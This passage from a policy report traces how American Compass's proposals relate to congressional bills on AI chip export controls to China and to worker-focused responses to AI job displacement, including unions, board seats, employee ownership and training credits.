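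On December 3, 2026, Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His admission strengthens the case for American Compass's less dramatic recommendations on enforcement, because a wider ban would do little about chips that are already being smuggled.

### What the four bills would do

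Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers a right of first refusal on advanced chips. A chipmaker could not have exported these chips to China or other countries under an arms embargo while American orders went unfilled, but it could still have sold spare stock to China.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast, would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales. Under the version his committee approved, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before licensing the sale of chips such as the H200 to China, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. This is a weak check because the president could veto the resolution. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales over the decades, and none has blocked a sale. For more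 powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the department would have to refuse every license. It would also have to refuse licenses for chips that companies first marketed after January 1, 2026, and designed to fall just under the bill's performance limit, as Nvidia had done with the H20 under earlier rules.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. According to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, starting with technology that verifies their location.

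The MATCH Act covers the machines used to make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and China can't buy those. But China can buy many of the older "deep ultraviolet" (DUV) machines, and 70 percent of ASML's DUV sales in 2024 went there. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban DUV exports to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would extend its rules to foreign products that depend on American technology.

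### Which ideas came first?

Most of American Compass's recommendations have a counterpart in a bill, but in several cases the bill or another group's report is older.

| American Compass's recommendation | Closest bill | Who was first | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban advanced AI chips, including remote access | AI OVERWATCH Act, December 2025 | American Compass preceded the bill, but federal chip controls date from 2022 | The bill allows H200 sales after notice to Congress |
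| Ban advanced chipmaking equipment | MATCH Act, April 2026 | A House Select Committee report of October 7, 2025 | The bill gives allies a fixed deadline |
| More money for enforcement | None of the four | The AI Action Plan, July 2025, had called for more enforcement capacity | No counterpart |
| Location verification | Chip Security Act, May 2025 | The bill, by about five months | American Compass would also track chipmaking machines |
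| Whistleblower channel | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, April 2025 | The bill, by about six months | The bill adds incentives for informants |

American Compass acknowledges these influences in its paper's notes, which cite both older bills and describe its equipment proposals as "broadly consonant" with the Select Committee's. The GAIN AI Act also predates the paper, since the Senate had included it in its version of the NDAA by October 9, 2025.

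The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline is the idea most likely to have come from American Compass. The paper, published about five months before the bill appeared, proposed an "escalation process" that would let allies adopt their own controls before Washington imposed American ones, and the deadline does much the same thing. But a grace period is an obvious thing to offer a friendly government before threatening its companies, and no sponsor has credited American Compass with the idea.

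### From committee to the defense bill

The GAIN AI Act failed first, when negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill in December 2025 after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, a week after Cass testified. Sacks had publicly opposed the bill, sharing a post that described it as an assault on the president's authority and writing, "Correct." Around a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days in very similar language, and two of them made the same typing error. Mast accused Nvidia of paying them, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection, and no one has established who was behind the campaign.

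The committee then passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March and the MATCH Act 36–8 in April. It also passed the whistleblower bill at the April markup, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. On April 30, Banks introduced a Senate version of AI OVERWATCH with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. It kept some of the purpose of his earlier bill by requiring the Commerce Department to certify that exports to China did not reduce supply for American customers.

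In July, Banks got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Senate package would also include the Chip Security and MATCH Acts, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. American Compass then turned to the House. On August 27, its policy director, Chris Griswold, joined the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action in asking Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to keep all three bills in the final text. Their letter, which the foundation published as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), quoted the same passage of the AI Action Plan that Cass had used in January. By late September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip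 Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

A scandal at Nvidia then changed the politics. In November Huang stepped down as chief executive amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose Nvidia chips Chinese firms used remotely. He returned to the job before the end of the month. The Commerce Department moved to close the remote-access loophole, which American Compass had wanted closed a year earlier. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had disclosed the department's approval of the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. The figures count approvals, not completed sales, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

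Two of American Compass's most prominent gala guests took a softer line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Huang told senators that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Some conservatives outside the administration, including Tiahrt (2026) in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, also wanted the chip provisions removed.

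Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on December 3, the day Huang testified. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the three bills in the defense package and needed only Scott's approval. At the hearing, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act.

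As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. According to Faisal, it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Exporters could satisfy the Chip Security Act with either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. If this became law, American Compass would get much of what it asked for but not its central demand, because the H200 could still be sold to China with a license.

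### American Compass among the other supporters

Many organizations supported these bills, and some of them know more about chips than American Compass does. Like Cass, FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, endorsed AI OVERWATCH. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser who chairs the foundation's China program, testified to Mast's committee on the same day as Cass. Much of the technical evidence in American Compass's paper comes from researchers at the Institute for Progress, the Center for a New American Security and SemiAnalysis.

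The committee chairmen had the power to move the bills and their own reasons to do so. Mast wrote AI OVERWATCH. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, investigated sales of chipmaking equipment before American Compass published its paper and later cosponsored the MATCH Act. Banks was already fighting Nvidia over the GAIN AI Act when the paper came out, and nothing on record shows that American Compass gave him the idea.

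American Compass added an economic argument aimed at Republicans. FDD Action concentrated on China's military, while Cass presented chip sales as a repeat of the trade policies that Trump had campaigned against. Cass also used the AI Action Plan much as the Chip Security Act's sponsors later did. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act in March, both Moolenaar and the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, said that it advanced Trump's plan, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*. They didn't need Cass to make that connection, because the plan itself recommends location verification.

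American Compass made its most specific request in the August letter, and House leaders eventually granted it. But the Senate had already settled on the three bills in July, and the Nvidia scandal broke before the House and Senate finished negotiating. The letter shows that American Compass lobbied for the outcome alongside two larger conservative networks, but there is no evidence that it changed Johnson's or Scalise's mind.

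## AI, jobs and unions

American Compass has fewer Republican allies on jobs than on chips, where it joined a large Republican coalition. Its most prominent partner on jobs is a union, the Teamsters. Its fullest statement on the subject is *For Whom the Machine Toils*, a collection of twelve essays and interviews published in September 2025. The collection's thesis is that automation makes workers more productive, but that they share in the gains only if they have the bargaining power to claim them.

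Griswold opens the collection with a story about David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. According to *Productivity, Power, and Purpose*, Ricardo assured Parliament in 1819 that machinery could not reduce employment. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book conceding that it could, because an owner might earn the same profit with fewer workers and have no reason to hire the rest for anything else.

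### "Two Cheers for Automation"

Cass wrote the central essay, "Two Cheers for Automation", for American Compass. He imagines a device that halves the time it takes to make a widget. A factory that makes 10,000 widgets a day could then dismiss half its workers, or keep them all and make 20,000. If the device is a robot arm, people call it automation and expect layoffs, but hardly anyone worries about jobs when a training course speeds up the work by the same amount. Cass concludes that what happens to workers usually depends less on the technology than on whether the firm expands, who builds the new equipment, and how the firm divides the savings between wages and profits.

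Cass argues from history that the same kinds of machines have had opposite effects. In the early Industrial Revolution, children came to make up half of Britain's textile workers. In the mid-twentieth century, when American unions were at their strongest, factory productivity rose quickly but output rose even faster, so wages and employment both grew. Cass blames the factory job losses since 2000 on cheap imports and weak investment. If robots had taken the jobs, one would expect productivity to have grown faster than in the postwar decades, but it has grown more slowly. He therefore wants American companies to automate faster, but under policies that push them to hire and train Americans.

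In the same essay Cass dismissed AI's effect so far as "froth without impact". Productivity in mid-2025 was exactly where the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in early 2020, before ChatGPT existed. He also calculated that if AI let half of today's workers produce all of today's output within 25 years, productivity would grow by only 2.8 percent a year. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the 25-year period. Over ten years, the same change would require growth of about 7 percent a year.

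Cass allows that technology might be "a genuine threat to workers" if the economy grew by 10 percent a year, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed as the test of truly transformative AI. That threshold is very high, and national averages can hide the destruction of a whole occupation. The number of American travel agents, for example, fell by 70 percent between 2000 and 2020 without any such boom.

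### Board seats, shares and training

The collection's proposals mostly avoid traditional unions. Marty Manley, a former union organizer and assistant labor secretary, says in "Worker Power in the Age of AI", written for American Compass, that such unions "cannot help much". They represent fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers. American law generally has them bargain with one company at a time, and a company that accepts limits on new technology fears losing business to rivals that haven't.

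Manley would add worker representatives to corporate boards, an idea that Griswold and Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio also support. He would also legalize works councils, elected committees that discuss matters such as scheduling and new technology with management. Federal labor law makes these councils hard to set up because it bans employer-funded worker organizations to prevent sham unions.

Germany and most of Scandinavia have had workers on company boards for years. Manley acknowledges that, according to the research, these seats increase business investment but do not raise pay, output or layoffs. This is awkward for the collection's thesis because it suggests that workers can gain a voice in a company without gaining a larger share of its income.

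Employee ownership would give workers a share directly. In *Don't Rage Against the Machines*, Jack Moriarty of the Lafayette Square Institute recommends employee stock ownership plans, which Congress created in 1974. A trust borrows money to buy a company's shares, often from a retiring founder, and the company repays the loan out of its earnings. Workers receive the shares gradually, pay nothing for them, and cash them in when they leave. About three million people work at the roughly 6,000 private companies with such plans. Moriarty cites a 2024 study of American factories in which employee-owned firms were more likely to adopt robots. That fits the theory that workers who own shares have less to fear from machines, though companies that choose employee ownership may already differ from others.

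Ashwin Lalendran, a venture capitalist, and Brent Parton, a former Labor Department official, point out in *An Industrious Workforce for the AI Decade* that companies deploy new AI tools every three to six months, while many training courses take years. They would give firms with fewer than 500 employees a refundable tax credit for running apprenticeships. The government would pay part of the credit at the start and the rest only if trainees finished, stayed and earned more.

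### Jack Clark on slowing AI down

Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, was more worried than his hosts about how fast AI was spreading. In his written discussion with Cass, Griswold and the labor-market researcher Matt Sigelman, published by American Compass, he said AI had spread as far in two years as the internet had in five. He conceded that AI companies have a responsibility to publish the best data they can on where their systems are being used. He also doubted that every displaced worker would find a good new job. He thought programmers could probably move to other work but was less sure about copywriters.

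Cass asked whether regulation should ever slow AI's adoption, noting that some economists now wish globalization had come more gradually. Clark was wary because he thought such rules tend to accumulate until nobody can remove them, as in nuclear power. He also doubted that AI companies could do much to steer their systems toward helping workers instead of replacing them, since customers adapt the same model to many tasks. Sigelman thought a slowdown would put American firms behind foreign ones, although he expected AI to displace far more workers than the internet had.

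Griswold was "not (yet) convinced" that AI differs from earlier technologies. He argued that the outcome depends on whether companies use it to produce more or to cut staff, and that workers with a voice can influence that choice.

Anthropic sells AI, so Clark's preference for better data over restrictions suits his company. But he also said the government might consider options less favorable to Anthropic, such as taxing automation or subsidizing the people it displaced, if a dollar spent on AI came to earn a hundred dollars with almost no human labor.

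### Cass between Karp and O'Brien

At the Labor + AI Summit in 2026, Cass moderated a discussion between Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, and Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters. Judging by their statements elsewhere, the two men agree on more than their jobs would suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that Karp called fears that AI would eliminate skilled labor jobs unfounded, as Palantir launched a campaign to promote optimism about AI. He is more worried about office work, and in March 2026 he warned other technology executives that the government would nationalize their industry if they took everyone's white-collar job and also spurned the military, according to Fortune (2026).

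O'Brien also expects AI to hit office workers hardest. In *On Implementation and Innovation*, his 2025 interview with Cass, he predicted a "pandemic" of white-collar job losses and said AI would not eliminate many of his members' jobs. He conceded that unions cannot stop technology, and was certain that the first Teamsters, who drove horses, had resisted the truck. But he disputes management's right to introduce it alone. The Teamsters' contract with UPS requires the company to discuss new technology with the union well in advance. If they can't agree on creating full-time jobs, an arbitrator can decide whether the company should have created them.

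O'Brien had argued that the backhoe replaced men with shovels but created work for drivers and mechanics. Cass replied that the new jobs didn't necessarily go to the men who had been replaced. O'Brien proposed retraining, provided that pay and benefits held up. He also said that if companies save money by cutting accountants and middle managers, the remaining workers should demand some of it. He told listeners not to feel bad for the people who lost those jobs.

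Other unions represent office workers, so they cannot be so detached. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a labor movement split over data centers, which have created a boom in work for electricians and other building trades while the rest of commercial construction shrinks. An official of an electricians' local in Virginia defended data centers in the *New York Times* in August. The president of the office workers' union replied that labor should unite against them because of the technology they make possible.

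Driverless vehicles put O'Brien's own members most at risk, and he wants more than consultation on them. He has called for a federal rule requiring a safety driver in robotaxis, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Cass is more hopeful about driverless trucks. In "Two Cheers for Automation" he imagines a former long-haul driver who oversees a fleet from a control center, unloads deliveries for part of the day, earns more and gets home for dinner. He doesn't say how many such jobs there would be for each current driver.

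### Hawley, Bannon and the optimists

Hawley, who opposes driverless trucks altogether, is closer to O'Brien than to Cass on this point. He is also much more alarmed about jobs in general. When he introduced a bill on AI layoffs in November 2025, he cited projections that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

That bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, is modest compared with his rhetoric. Hawley wrote it with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. It would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Labor Department each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. Clark wanted AI developers to publish data on how customers use their systems, while this bill would put the duty on employers. Employers know more about their own layoffs, but they have reasons to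 misstate the cause. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

Hawley's Faster Labor Contracts Act aims to shorten the delay, often more than a year, between workers voting for a union and getting a first contract. Employers would have to start bargaining within ten days of a request. If there were no contract after 90 days, either side could call in a mediator, and if mediation failed after another 30 days, arbitrators would impose a contract. The bill does not mention AI. It would matter for AI mainly because it could help a new union get a technology clause like the one at UPS before the technology arrived.

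Bannon wants to go further than either bill. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI would "eviscerate" entry-level jobs for people under 30. In October 2025, he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which American Compass's collection does not propose.

The tech right mostly denies that there is a problem. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, a16z points out that farming once employed about a third of American workers and only about 2 percent by 2017, yet the tractor did not cause permanent unemployment. Cass would agree with that history, but he disputes the assumption that workers will do well during the transition no matter how much power they have.

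The free-market right expects a flexible labor market to adjust to AI. In *The End of Work*, the American Enterprise Institute suggests that AI will spread expertise, letting nurses handle more diagnoses and paralegals draft harder documents. Early studies of programmers and customer-support staff find that AI helps the less experienced most. But if beginners can do an expert's work with AI, employers may also be able to hire fewer beginners.

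### Workers whom AI replaces outright

Bargaining rights are of limited use to workers whom a company can replace outright with AI, because workers bargain by threatening to withhold labor the company needs. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (2026) concludes that displacement will make organizing harder but also more necessary.

The evidence on whether this is happening is mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* describes research that found no general displacement in the United States or Europe. In one Danish study, economists matched survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with government records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. In *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later*, Rogers (2026) is also unworried by the layoffs that employers have linked to AI, and blames hype for the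 slump in jobs.

Young workers seem to be faring worse. Stanford economists who studied payroll data found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year, according to Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026). Both findings could be true, because a company can stop hiring beginners without cutting the hours or pay of its existing staff. Layoff counts would also miss this change. The Stanford result doesn't prove that AI replaced anyone. As Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains, "exposure" measures how likely AI is to affect an occupation, whether by replacing its workers or by helping them.

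In 2025 Cass attributed graduates' trouble finding work to a trend at least five years old and to the failings of colleges. That explanation fits a slow decline better than a sudden fall concentrated in the fields where AI is most useful.

If employers are cutting entry-level hiring, most of American Compass's proposals would not help the people affected. Unions, works councils and worker board seats represent people who already have jobs. Employee ownership helps workers who lose their jobs, because they can cash in their shares, but it offers nothing to graduates who haven't been hired. Training subsidies could help newcomers, but the main Republican bill of this kind, Senator Tom Cotton's American Workforce Act, excludes people with bachelor's degrees, who fill many of the office jobs exposed to AI.

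Griswold comes closest to answering the objection. He rejects the usual alternative, a universal basic income, because he thinks it would repeat the mistake of globalization, when policymakers destroyed good jobs and assumed that compensation would make up for the loss. Cass made a similar complaint at a conference described by Harvard's Ash Center, where he summed up the old approach as taxing the winners and sending the losers a check. Both want policy to steer companies toward creating new work instead. That is a reasonable goal, but it leaves open what the government should do for a copywriter whose occupation disappears anyway. In the discussion with Clark, Sigelman suggested long-term wage insurance, which would replace part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, though he admitted that it has no track record.

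### How many Republicans agree?

Republicans have backed several parts of this agenda, but American Compass's connection to the bills varies.

| Bill | Sponsors | American Compass's documented part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Labor Contracts Act | Hawley and Moreno, with Democrats including Cory Booker | Discussed it with O'Brien on its podcast and recommended his essay supporting it | Introduced March 2025 |
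| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley and Warner | None on record | Introduced November 2025 |
| American Workforce Act | Cotton and Vance; Max Miller in the House | Cass proposed a "Workforce Training Grant" in 2022 | Introduced in the 2023–24 Congress, which ended without passing it |
| Works councils bill | Rubio and Vance | Published Manley's essay in favor of the idea the following year | Introduced in 2024; expired with that Congress |
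| American Ownership and Resilience Act | Bipartisan; Lori Chavez-DeRemer cosponsored an earlier version | Published Moriarty's essay supporting it | Pending in September 2025 |

There is no sign that Congress has enacted any of the five bills. Of the five, American Compass can best claim credit for the idea behind the American Workforce Act, which would give employers up to $9,000 for each worker they train on the job. Griswold's chapter in the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* lists Cass's earlier proposal beside the bill. The page for *Labor's Realignment in the AI Age with Sean M. O'Brien* shows that American Compass gave a platform to the leading union supporter of the Faster Labor Contracts Act, but not that it helped write the bill.

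Republican support is broadest for proposals that place the fewest demands on employers. At a Senate hearing on employee ownership in July 2025, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, the labor committee's chairman, praised it as good for workers and business, and Jon Husted of Ohio called it one of capitalism's "most virtuous forms". Chavez-DeRemer, then labor secretary, also supported it. Employee ownership plans rely on tax breaks and on owners who are willing to sell. The Faster Labor Contracts Act, by contrast, would let arbitrators impose terms on an employer, and Hawley and Moreno were the only Republicans among the senators who introduced it.

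Bills not passed before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse. Democrats, who are friendlier to unions, will then control the committees, but a labor bill will still need Republican votes to reach sixty in the Senate, and Trump's signature.
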